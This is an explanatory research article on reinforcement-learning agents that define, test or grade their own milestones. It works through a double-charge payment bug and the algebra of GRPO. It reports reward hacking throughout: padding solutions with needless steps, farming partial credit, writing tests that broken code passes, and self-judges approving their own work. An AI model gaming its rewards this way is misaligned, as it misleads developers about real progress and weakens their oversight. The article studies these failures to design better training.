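# Agents that define their own milestones and are rewarded for reaching them

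## What does it mean for an agent to set its own milestones?

A milestone is an intermediate result that earns an AI agent reward during training. An agent sets its own milestones when it helps decide what they are or whether it has reached them. An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop. It reads something about its surroundings (a file, a web page, the output of a program), chooses an action, observes the result, and repeats until it finishes or runs out of turns. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. People usually decide beforehand what earns reward, but in a fast-growing line of research the model decides part of it. The model may pick the intermediate goals, write the practice tasks, write the tests or grade the results, and its reward then depends on those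 choices.

### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action. The training system gives each rollout a numerical score, the *reward*. An *update* then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions from well-rewarded rollouts more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

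Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write an agent's reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ as

$$R(s_t,a_t)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{task}} & \text{on completing the task}\\ r_{\text{sub}}(s_t,a_t) & \text{for progress at a single step}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The term $r_{\text{task}}$ is an *outcome reward* when it comes from a check outside the policy. The $r_{\text{sub}}$ terms are rewards for reaching milestones. Training raises the expected sum of all these rewards, with later ones discounted, and a point from $r_{\text{sub}}$ counts like any other point, regardless of who wrote the rule that grants it.

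An update also needs some standard for whether a given reward is good or bad. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the result with the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular through the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, drops that network. The policy makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

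$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the group.

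This scheme works less well on long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods divide credit among actions, reports that agent rollouts typically last 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. So if a wrong command at turn 3 leads to a penalty, GRPO penalizes the dozens of correct actions after it just as much.

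Success is also rare on long tasks, so many groups of attempts contain none. For example, an agent that gets each of twenty necessary steps right 80% of the time completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts, and only about 9% of groups of eight include a success. But it completes the first ten steps in about 11% of attempts, and about 60% of groups include at least one attempt that gets that far. With a reward at the halfway point, the agent can learn from differences between attempts even when none of them completes the task.

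In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write that when a final goal is hard to reach directly, it helps to make the agent more likely to reach meaningful milestones on the way. The benefit depends heavily on the milestones being meaningful. In their training, a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than the agent, judges whether the agent has reached a subgoal.

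### Proposer, solver and verifier

Any rewarded milestone involves three roles. The *proposer* sets the goal, the *solver* tries to reach it, and the *verifier* decides whether the solver succeeded. In ordinary training, people are the proposers, the model is the solver, and a program such as a test suite is the verifier. The names vary between papers, and *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) calls the roles Challenger, Solver and Judge.

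One language model can do all three jobs, because its behaviour depends on its prompt, the text it starts from. The same weights can write a question under one prompt, answer it under another and score the answer under a third. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, train a single small model this way. After each cycle, one update computed from the rewards of all three roles changes the shared weights, so what the model learns while solving also changes how it proposes and judges. Chu and colleagues instead make the Judge a separate reward model, a network that turns a response into a score, though they train it in the same loop.

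### Four arrangements in a payment module

An online shop has a bug in its payment module. When a customer's connection drops and the browser sends the order again, the shop charges the card twice. The shop's engineers ask a coding agent to fix it. They have a set of acceptance tests that the agent can't read or edit, and the outcome reward is 1 if the repaired code passes them all and 0 otherwise. If this is the only reward, the agent has no influence over what counts as success. Developers can give it some influence in four ways.

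An agent may choose subgoals within its task. If it is fixing a bug that charges customers twice, it might write "reproduce the double charge", then "find the code that handles repeated orders", then "return the original receipt when an order arrives twice". It might also write "open the settings file", which it can do every time without coming any closer to a repair. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes at every turn whether it is keeping or switching its subgoal, then the subgoal, then its action. The reward still comes only from the environment, so reaching a subgoal brings no reward by itself. *Multi²* (2026) rewards subgoals, which makes them milestones. Its planner and executor work under separate prompts, and in two text-based environments that otherwise reward only finishing the task, the executor also receives an internal reward when it satisfies the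 planner's current subgoal.

An agent can also write whole training tasks. In the shop's code, it might delete the check that recognises a repeated order number and then, under a different prompt, have to repair the damage. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does almost exactly this with real software, using one policy for both roles. As bug-injector, the policy explores a code repository, works out how to run the tests, and produces two patches, one that breaks the code and one that weakens the tests so they miss the bug. Programs check the result, for instance by confirming that tests which passed before the break now fail. As solver, the policy is given the removed test requirements and must write code that meets them. The policy largely decides whether the next exercise is a missing line or a subtle timing fault.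 Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two earlier systems from 2025, use no outside data, not even repositories.

Setting a task and writing its test are separate powers, so an agent may write the test for a task that someone else set. For the shop, a test that sends the same order twice and counts the charges is better than one that confirms that the payment page loads. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a model tries out a set of tools and then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a function that checks the answer, an example solution, and three examples of failure. A program discards the task if the example solution fails the check or if any of the failures passes it. The same model then trains on the remaining tasks, and the function it wrote for each one gives a reward of 1 or 0.

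When no program can check the work, a *rubric*, or list of scoring criteria, can take the place of a test. If the engineers also wanted a written account of the fault, the agent's rubric could require the account to state the cause and the number of customers affected, or it could require a polite tone. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes a rubric and then an answer. It is rewarded for meeting its own rubric and for meeting a reference rubric from an outside dataset.

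The last power is judging whether a milestone has been reached. An agent with this power reads its own repair, declares the double charge fixed, and is rewarded for that declaration. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek, a large developer, used votes from DeepSeek-V3 itself as feedback on open-ended questions. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy's weights as a critic. The critic compares each line of reasoning with the others in its group, and the trainer adds the average of those comparisons, at equal weight, to an outcome reward. *Multi-Agent Evolve* has no outcome reward. Half of the Solver's reward is the Judge's score and half is for correct formatting, while the Judge is rewarded only for printing a score that a program can read, whether or not the score is right.

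The same model often both sets the task and judges the result. Wei and colleagues' bug-injector writes both the task and the script that tests it, and a model that grades open-ended answers has often written the questions too.

### The conflict of interest

In all of these arrangements, once reaching a milestone earns reward, the policy helps set the standard it is rewarded for meeting. It can therefore earn more either by getting better at the work or by making the standard easier to meet. The update does not distinguish between the two, so standards can slip without any intention to cheat. Suppose one rollout in the payment module writes a demanding test and fails it, while another passes a test it wrote to check only that the page loads. The second rollout gets the higher reward and so the positive advantage, and the update makes everything in it more probable, including the easy test.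 *Think-with-Rubrics* describes this risk in its own method, where a policy could write "a minimal set of trivial and easily satisfied criteria" to raise its reward. The strength of this incentive depends on the exact reward rule.

An agent that sets its own goals can also be drawn to ones that are too hard. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, part of the Proposer's reward is one minus the Solver's average score, so the Proposer gains when the Solver does badly. A bug-writer rewarded this way might scatter a fault across ten unrelated files, which is hard to repair and teaches little about payments. It might also find one deletion that works and repeat it with small changes. Even a well-chosen task can have a test that passes on broken code, and a bug can be wrongly graded as "fixed" when the test is sound. Each of these problems needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For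 example, a bonus for difficulty discourages trivial bugs but encourages tangled ones.

### Why developers accept it

Developers let agents set their own milestones mostly because human-written tasks are expensive. An agent needs many tasks to practise on, and Zhou and colleagues describe writing them by hand as costly, laborious and ultimately impossible to scale. *AutoDataBench* (2026) traces the bottleneck to experts, who either write the tasks or maintain the software that generates them. In both cases an expert has to define a correct result, so every new field needs new experts. If models could do that work, the supply of training data would grow with computing power. Developers have to delegate even more for open-ended tasks. These have no ready-made check, so a model that writes one must also write the reward for it, as *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*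 (2026) points out.

A group of attempts that all fail or all succeed gives GRPO no learning signal, so the useful tasks are those that the current policy sometimes solves, and that set shifts as the policy improves. A proposer inside the training loop can, at least in principle, adjust its tasks to follow that shift, which a fixed collection cannot do. Chu and colleagues select for this by keeping the tasks on which the Solver's scores vary most.

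The more ambitious reason for self-set milestones concerns tasks beyond human ability. *Multi-Agent Evolve* argues that if models are to surpass people, they will probably need training signals that people could not have produced. Wei and colleagues argue similarly that software agents trained on human bug reports and tests mostly replay and refine what human programmers did. They contrast this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which surpassed the best human players by playing against itself, given only the rules. They add that human-made training signals are unreliable without a lot of inspection, which weakens the idea that self-set milestones replace something trustworthy.

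The comparison with AlphaZero is limited because the rules of chess determine who wins, and the player cannot rewrite them. Wei and colleagues see a further limit on models that learn only from themselves. They observe that a person shut in with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language and still not know what real codebases contain. Their own system therefore works on real repositories.

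The practice is now common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers on self-improving systems from 2024 to mid-2026. It places 340 under training in which a model generates its own data, rewards or teaching signal, and another 318 under work on evaluators, such as judges, verifiers and rubrics. Of the 1,250 papers, 74% appeared in 2026. The two categories include work beyond the four arrangements, and the proportions are rough because the survey's search deliberately added papers on evaluators and on self-play without outside data. The survey also leaves out whatever AI companies chose not to publish. By the survey's count, the signal that drives improvement is automatic in nearly all of these papers, and people audit the results and decide on deployment afterwards.

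## Why does paying for self-set milestones favour easy ones?

When the reward for reaching a milestone also trains the agent's choice of milestone, training favours the milestones the agent already reaches most often. This follows algebraically from the update rule.

### Selection by success rate

Suppose the policy begins each attempt by drawing one milestone $g$, with probability $p_g$, and then works towards it. It earns 1 if it reaches the milestone and 0 otherwise. Let $q_g$ be the share of attempts at $g$ that succeed. The policy's expected reward is the average success rate over the milestones it draws:

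$$\bar q=\sum_g p_g\,q_g$$

The policy computes its probabilities from a score $z_g$ for each milestone, with $p_g=e^{z_g}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Training moves every score in the direction that raises expected reward, by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \bar q}{\partial z_g}=p_g\,(q_g-\bar q).$$

So the score of $g$ rises when its success rate is above the average and falls when it is below. The formula does not include whether $g$ helps with the final task. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) gives the general principle that this family of methods, which includes PPO and GRPO, makes actions with above-average expected reward more probable and the others less so. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each score moves, but not whether it rises or falls.

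A coding agent might choose among three milestones. It reaches "all tests pass" in 20% of attempts, "patch file created" in 90%, and "README read" in 100% (a README is the text file that introduces a code repository). If it starts by choosing each equally often, the average success rate is 0.7 and the advantages are −0.5, +0.2 and +0.3. Training therefore immediately makes the agent less likely to choose "all tests pass", the only one of the three that shows the repair works.

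The average then rises, so the remaining milestones have to earn more to stay above it. By the time the agent draws the three in 5%, 35% and 60% of attempts, the average is 0.925, and "patch file created" now earns less than that too. Eventually the agent reads the README on every attempt, always earns 1 and stops learning.

This calculation holds the success rates fixed. In real training, success rates rise with practice, and a hard milestone could recover if the agent improved at it quickly enough. But the agent draws that milestone less and less often, so it gets less practice at it.

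*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar law for GRPO by sorting a model's responses into recurring types and tracking how common each type becomes. It compares the result to natural selection, because types that earn above-average reward become more common and the others die out. It also finds that among equally correct types, the one most common at the start eventually takes over. If that carries over to milestones, an agent with several milestones it is certain to reach would settle on the one it set most often at the start, so its goals would become repetitive as well as easy.

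The agent doesn't need to know how its reward works, or even that it has one, for this to happen. It only needs to set an easy milestone occasionally. When it earns a reward for reaching that milestone, the training update makes it more likely to set easy ones again.

### What makes a milestone trivial

Easy milestones aren't necessarily bad ones. An agent might manage to reproduce the double charge in 95% of attempts, and seeing the fault happen could make a repair far more likely. Rewriting the payment module in another programming language would be very hard and probably useless. What makes a milestone trivial is that reaching it does nothing for the final task, so the natural check is to compare

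$$P(\text{final success}\mid g\text{ reached})\quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{final success}\mid g\text{ not reached}).$$

Suppose 50% of the attempts that reproduce the fault end in a working repair, compared with 10% of the attempts that don't reproduce it. The 40-point gap suggests that reproducing the fault is a useful milestone. If the two rates were equal, the milestone would look trivial. We can't make this comparison for "README read", because the agent reaches that milestone in every attempt.

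The gap can mislead, though, because something else may cause both the milestone and the success. In a hypothetical case, half the bugs are simple, half are hard, and the milestone is "write a changelog entry", which has no effect on the repair. On simple bugs, the agent has time to write the entry in 90% of attempts and fixes the bug in 60%. On hard bugs, it writes the entry in 10% of attempts and fixes the bug in 10%. Within each group, the success rate is the same with or without the entry. But when all the attempts are pooled, those with an entry succeed 55% of the time and those without one succeed 15% of the time, which is again a gap of 40 points. The order of events can also produce a misleading gap. If an agent closes the ticket only after a successful repair, closing the ticket will correlate almost perfectly with success without contributing to it.

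Comparing attempts at the same bug removes some of this confounding. A better test is to require the milestone in a random half of the attempts and forbid it in the rest, but that takes many extra attempts.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about process rewards, which score an agent's individual steps. It argues that these rewards don't distinguish correct steps from effective ones, and that rewarding actions that work but don't advance the task can trap an agent in a poor strategy. The paper's own agents operate Android apps, and a language model extracts their milestones, such as "Search button clicked", from successful attempts. This ties the milestones to success more closely than letting the agents choose them freely would. But the paper notes that successful attempts also contain redundant steps, so a milestone taken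 from one may not have contributed to its success.

### Four routes to unearned reward

Choosing a lower goal is only one way to collect more. Suppose an agent sets $n$ milestones in an attempt, each worth $b$, and truly reaches each with probability $q$. The verifier accepts a milestone that the agent reached with probability $t$, and one that it missed with probability $f$. The expected milestone pay is then

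$$b\,n\,\big[\,q\,t+(1-q)\,f\,\big].$$

Setting lower goals raises $q$, and setting more goals raises $n$. The agent can raise $f$ by writing a looser test, which broken code passes, and a judge can raise it by judging leniently the work it has read. Getting better at the work also raises $q$, but it earns no more reward than lowering the goal does.

There is good evidence that agents can raise their reward by changing the number of goals. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a reward model to score its solutions. The share of steps judged correct made up 40% of the reward, and a verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%. The trained model split simple operations into needless sub-steps. A solution with one bad step in four scores 3/4 on the first part of the reward, but splitting its three good steps into nineteen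 raises that score to 19/20 without fixing the error. When they tried a formula that divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model instead packed whole solutions into a single step. So the number of goals can rise or fall, depending on how the formula counts them.

Models can inflate critiques in the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for covering the points that human critics had made. It learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Repeating an old step can be even easier than inventing a new one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps known to earn reward, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward of a response that loops without reaching the answer.

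With a loose test, an agent can earn almost as much reward from a demanding goal as from an easy one. If the agent achieves "all tests pass" in 20% of attempts, but its tests also accept 60% of the failures, it collects the reward in 68% of attempts. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of verifiers that make mistakes, training still reaches the right answers, only more slowly, as long as the verifier accepts correct work at a higher rate ($t$) than incorrect work ($f$). In experiments with a small model on Python programming, they deliberately added errors to the verdicts and saw the predicted reversal where $t$ and $f$ cross.

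That reassurance weakens when the agent writes the test, because the agent then influences $f$ and earns more when $f$ is higher. Selection among tests pushes $f$ up towards $t$. When $t=f$, the verdict carries no information about the work, and learning stops according to Rad and colleagues' analysis. They note, however, that error rates can shift as the policy and its verifier change together, and that their equation describes only the direction of learning at a given moment.

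Lenient verdicts are hard to spot from the training reward, because it rises just as it would if the work had improved, so detecting them requires a second judge. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge rejects, although the stronger judge can be wrong too. If the policy judges its own work, approving everything earns at least as much reward as honest work on any task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues treat manipulating a judge and rewriting tests as separate levels of exploitation, and expect models to move from the first to the second as they become more capable.

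### Does an outcome reward cure the problem?

An obvious response is to keep rewarding the final result as well. If fixing the bug brings a much larger reward than any milestone, the agent seems to have little reason to waste turns on the README.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for fixing a bug and 0.1 for each milestone it reaches. A direct plan sets no milestones and succeeds 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average. A second plan adds five milestones that the agent is certain to reach, but these use up turns needed for the repair, so the plan succeeds only 10% of the time. It earns an average of 0.1 from fixing bugs and 0.5 from the milestones, or 0.6 in total. Training therefore favours the second plan, even though it fixes a quarter as many bugs.

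A padded plan earns more than the direct one whenever its milestone rewards exceed the expected outcome reward it gives up, which here is 0.3. Reducing the reward per milestone may not be enough, because the agent can add more milestones. At 0.05 per milestone, the padded plan earns 0.35, less than the direct plan, but adding two more milestones it is sure to reach raises its total to 0.45 and puts it ahead again. The developer therefore has to limit the total milestone reward as well as the reward for each milestone.

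The outcome reward is also weakest on the tasks where developers most want milestones. If the direct plan succeeds only 2% of the time, padding can reduce the expected outcome reward by at most 0.02, and one guaranteed milestone worth 0.1 more than makes up for that.

GRPO can make this worse. Suppose a group has eight failed attempts, and the four padded ones each get a reward of 0.5 while the four direct ones get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If each milestone earned only 0.001, the rewards would be 0.005 and 0, but the advantages would still be about +1 and −1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, as is common on long tasks, making the milestone reward smaller therefore barely reduces its effect on the update. Bereket and Leskovec study a variant of GRPO that skips the division, so small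 rewards have only a small effect.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed padding in a real model. They trained a small model on competition mathematics, rewarding it for a correct final answer and adding a score for each reasoning step from a separate model. The trained model was less accurate than one rewarded for the final answer alone. Its solutions grew longer and gained many steps that contributed nothing, and eventually some steps were just a single word or an emoji. One such solution had a return of 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 1. *Stop Summation* (2025) also combined step rewards with a check on the final answer, and a run with doubled step rewards collapsed at training step 365.

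Milestone rewards can still help when the agent has less control over them. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, Zheng and colleagues' larger model succeeded on 44.0% of tasks with both milestone and outcome rewards, and on 39.7% with the outcome reward alone. Their agent has to meet the items on an existing list in order and can't add milestones to collect more reward. The weight on milestone rewards also shrinks during training. Gao and colleagues' model could create another rewarded step at any time, and I think this difference matters more than the presence of an outcome reward, which both had.

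### How this differs from gaming a fixed rule

The padded plan is a case of reward hacking in a precise sense. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that training uses. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

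$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from the direct plan $\pi$ to the padded plan $\pi'$ raises the proxy value from 0.4 to 0.6 but lowers the true value from 0.4 to 0.1, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may choose its action probabilities freely, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Nearly every milestone payment is therefore hackable, whoever sets the milestones. They stress, however, that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

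In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider that definition too restrictive for judging which proxies are reasonable. They start from a base policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward, and they call it hacking when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. The padded plan also counts as hacking under this definition. If an agent starts by using the two plans equally often, it fixes 25% of bugs, and the correlation between total pay and success across its finished attempts is about 0.83. A developer who checked this correlation before training would have found it reassuring, but training on total pay moves the agent to the padded plan and lowers its success rate to 10%.

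In the classic examples of reward hacking, someone other than the agent set the reward rule. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The agent had to discover a behaviour that the rule rewarded too highly, and the designers could then correct the rule. When an agent sets its own milestones, every check can be accurate. If it chooses reading the README as a milestone and then reads it, the verifier is right to confirm that. The fault lies in the agent's choice of milestone, so repairing the check wouldn't help.

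Formally, choosing a milestone is another action under a single fixed rule, "earn 1 for reaching whatever you chose", so Skalse and colleagues' definition covers it. In practice, this exploit is easier to find. A boat-racing agent has to come across the right patch of water by chance, while a language model can write an easy milestone on its first attempt. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) extends the definition to agents that decide for themselves when a task is complete. It treats their judgments as a hackable proxy, which more capable agents optimize more effectively while real results stagnate.

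### When the argument applies

The argument's main assumption is that the choice of milestone is trained on the reward for reaching it. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes a game-playing agent that avoids this. A Manager sets goals, and a Worker earns extra reward for following them. The Manager learns only from the game's own reward, so it gains nothing from an easy goal that doesn't improve the score. The Manager also learns the internal representation in which it expresses its goals, and it could in principle match goals to outcomes by changing that representation. The training rule prevents this, which the paper says "avoids trivial solutions".

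In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (2021), the manager chooses a target for the worker, then earns a reward if the worker reaches it and a penalty if the worker fails. The manager also earns a reward for the final goal. A nearby, useless target would therefore earn the manager more reward than a distant, useful one, unless the final reward made up the difference.

In language-model agents, one model often writes both the milestones and the actions, so training has to separate the two deliberately. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so a reward for reaching a milestone also reinforces the words that set it. Peng and colleagues also train the choice of subgoal, with separate advantages for switching subgoals, selecting them and acting on them, but they use only the environment's reward, so this incentive to set easy subgoals doesn't arise.

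Training drifts towards easy milestones only if the update also compares different milestones. If the trainer fixes the milestone first and then draws a group of attempts at it, GRPO compares README attempts only with other README attempts. They all earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't favour the easy milestone. The drift returns when attempts in the same group can choose different milestones, or when a separate reward trains the proposer on how often the solver succeeds.

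For an agent to drift towards easier milestones, those milestones must also be available, and the agent must sometimes choose them. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, training can't create a type of response that starts with zero probability. Making the agent choose from a short list of approved milestones would therefore limit the drift, but an agent that writes its milestones in free text will almost always have some chance of writing an easy one.

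Finally, the argument holds only if the reward rises with the success rate. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one method that rewards the proposer most for goals of intermediate difficulty, so the proposer has no reason to prefer a goal that the solver always reaches. Such goals can still be useless, because the solver may fail at one half the time due to randomness in the environment and have nothing to learn from it. The argument also fails for potential-based rewards. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) explains that these rewards leave the best policy for the original task unchanged.

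## Do agents choose trivial subgoals within a task?

In earlier reinforcement learning research, agents that divided their own tasks into subgoals often did so in trivial ways, and researchers had to design corrections. Recent language-model agents mostly set sensible subgoals. But the agents described below aren't rewarded for reaching subgoals they chose, so their behavior doesn't show what would happen if developers started rewarding them for it.

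### Options and skills before language models

The older work used small neural networks that controlled simulated robots or played video games. Much of it built on the *option*. An option is a way of behaving that lasts for several steps, such as walking to a door, plus a rule for when to stop. Programmers first wrote options by hand. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) instead trained the behaviors, the stopping rules and the choice between options together, using only the task's own reward.

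The stopping rule depends on a comparison. Write $Q(s,\omega)$ for the reward the agent expects if it carries on with option $\omega$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ for what it expects if it stops and chooses again. Training makes the option more likely to stop when

$$A(s,\omega)=Q(s,\omega)-V(s)$$

is negative, and less likely when it is positive. But if the agent always picks the best option, $V(s)$ equals the highest of the $Q$ values, so $A$ can be zero but never positive. Whenever another option looks slightly better, even through an estimation error, the current one becomes more likely to stop, and nothing pushes the other way. The options shrank towards single steps, which made them ordinary actions under another name. Bacon and colleagues noticed this and added a small constant to $A$, so that an option could carry on if it was nearly the best.

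Sometimes the opposite happened, and the agent used one option for the whole task. The agent chooses an option more often if it does well early, so that option gets more training, and a single flexible option can solve the task without the others. Vezhnevets and colleagues list both this outcome and its opposite as known trivial solutions.

*When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) treats the added constant as a *deliberation cost* $\eta$, which the agent incurs whenever it stops one option and picks another. The stopping rule therefore depends on $A+\eta$. If carrying on is worth 9.8 and the best alternative is worth 10, then $A$ is −0.2 and the option tends to stop. With $\eta=0.5$, the sum is +0.3 and the option tends to continue. In the paper's Atari experiments, options ended at almost every step without the cost and lasted longer as the cost rose. The designer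 can therefore control how long options last, but a long option isn't necessarily useful, and too high a cost brings back the single option that never ends.

These agents earned nothing for completing an option. Their options became trivial because the task reward didn't depend on having good ones. Skill discovery, another line of work from the same period, came closer to paying agents by their own standard. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave simulated robots no task at all. Before each attempt, their method, DIAYN, draws a skill number $Z$ at random, and the robot has to behave so that an observer could work out the number from the states $S$ it visits. The aim is to raise the *mutual information* between the two:

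$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the skill number before seeing the state, and $H(Z\mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Drawing every number with equal probability fixes the first term at its maximum, so the robot can improve the objective only by reducing the second. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to guess the skill from the state. At each step the robot receives a reward of $\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$, where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing it. The behavior for each skill emerges from training the robot and the discriminator together, without anyone specifying it.

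With four skills, a robot earns $\log 4$, or about 1.39, for reaching a state that identifies its current skill with certainty. It can earn this by running in four different directions, once the paths have separated, or by standing still in four slightly different poses, which are much easier to learn and earn the reward almost from the first step. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gave this as the reason such agents often settled on nearly static skills. Stretching every distance leaves mutual information unchanged, so poses a centimetre apart earn as much as destinations ten metres apart, provided the discriminator can distinguish them. The paper's method rewards movement across a learned map of states that can't exaggerate distances, so the robot has to travel far to earn much.

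In DIAYN, the agent helps define the standard it is rewarded for meeting, and often drifts to a version that is easy to meet, such as holding a pose. Some simulated robots did learn to run and do flips, and a four-legged one explored better when the discriminator was given only the position of the robot's body.

### Subgoals trained on the final result

Whether a language-model agent has the same incentive to choose trivial subgoals depends on who sets the subgoal, who declares it reached and what reward trains the choice. In HiPER, a system by Peng and colleagues, one model writes a keep-or-switch decision, a subgoal and an action at every turn. The trained model sets its own subgoals and moves from one to the next without anyone declaring them reached. Its choice of subgoals is trained mainly on the final result.

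Each of the three decisions gets its own advantage, based on two learned predictions of future reward. $V^{\text{high}}$ applies when the agent is about to set a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}$ applies when it is working on a particular one. An action earns credit for improving on $V^{\text{low}}$ while the subgoal lasts. Switching earns credit when $V^{\text{high}}$ is above $V^{\text{low}}$, which means that a new subgoal looks more promising than the current one. The subgoal itself earns credit according to

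$$\delta_k=\tilde r_k+\tilde\gamma_k\,V^{\text{high}}(s_{\text{end}})-V^{\text{high}}(s_{\text{start}}),$$

where $\tilde r_k$ is the reward that arrived while the subgoal was active, $\tilde\gamma_k$ is a discount for the time it took, and the two states are those at its end and its start. The full estimate adds the same quantity for later subgoals, with decreasing weight.

Suppose fixing the payment module is worth 10 points and the agent has a 20% chance of fixing it, so its predicted reward is 2. If pursuing the subgoal "find the code that handles repeated orders" raises that chance to 50%, the predicted reward rises to 5 and the subgoal earns about 3 points of credit. The subgoal "open the settings file" is easy to reach, but it leaves the predicted reward at 2, so it earns no credit, or slightly negative credit after discounting.

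With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO, the best earlier method in the comparison, completed 90.8% and 75.2%. Part of the gain may come just from making the model name its subgoals. When Peng and colleagues used the same output format with PPO on a smaller model, ALFWorld success rose from 68.2% to 81.3%, although with GRPO it fell from 71.1% to 69.8%. In another team's comparison, based on 3-billion-parameter models, HiPER completed 88.3% of ALFWorld tasks, fewer than GiGPO's 93.8% (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *HIPIF*).

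Training on the final result didn't remove every trivial pattern. HiPER's reward also includes a small penalty for badly formatted output and another for every turn on which the agent keeps its subgoal. Peng and colleagues added the second penalty partly to stop the agent from committing to one subgoal for a whole episode, much as a single option used to take over. Harb and colleagues, by contrast, penalized their agent for switching. HiPER's smaller model completed 76.6% of ALFWorld tasks without the penalty for keeping a subgoal and 95.3% with a penalty of 0.3 per turn.

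The penalty for keeping a subgoal gives agents an incentive to rewrite it on every turn, which would avoid the penalty entirely. In a ten-turn ALFWorld episode printed in the paper, the agent keeps its subgoal on seven turns and loses 0.3 points each time, or 2.1 in total, compared with 10 points for success. The agents switched subgoals more often early in training, but the rate then levelled off and they learned to hold a subgoal for several turns.

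In the same episode, the agent's task is to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. Its first subgoal is to find and cool a cup, but it drops this as soon as it has picked the cup up. Its second is to cool the cup and put it in a cabinet, and it drops that once the cup is cold. Leaving two of its three subgoals half-finished does no harm because the cup still reaches the cabinet. In the paper's WebShop example, the first subgoal repeats most of the customer's request, despite an instruction in the prompt not to use the entire task as a subgoal. If completing subgoals earned reward, this loose wording would affect the reward.

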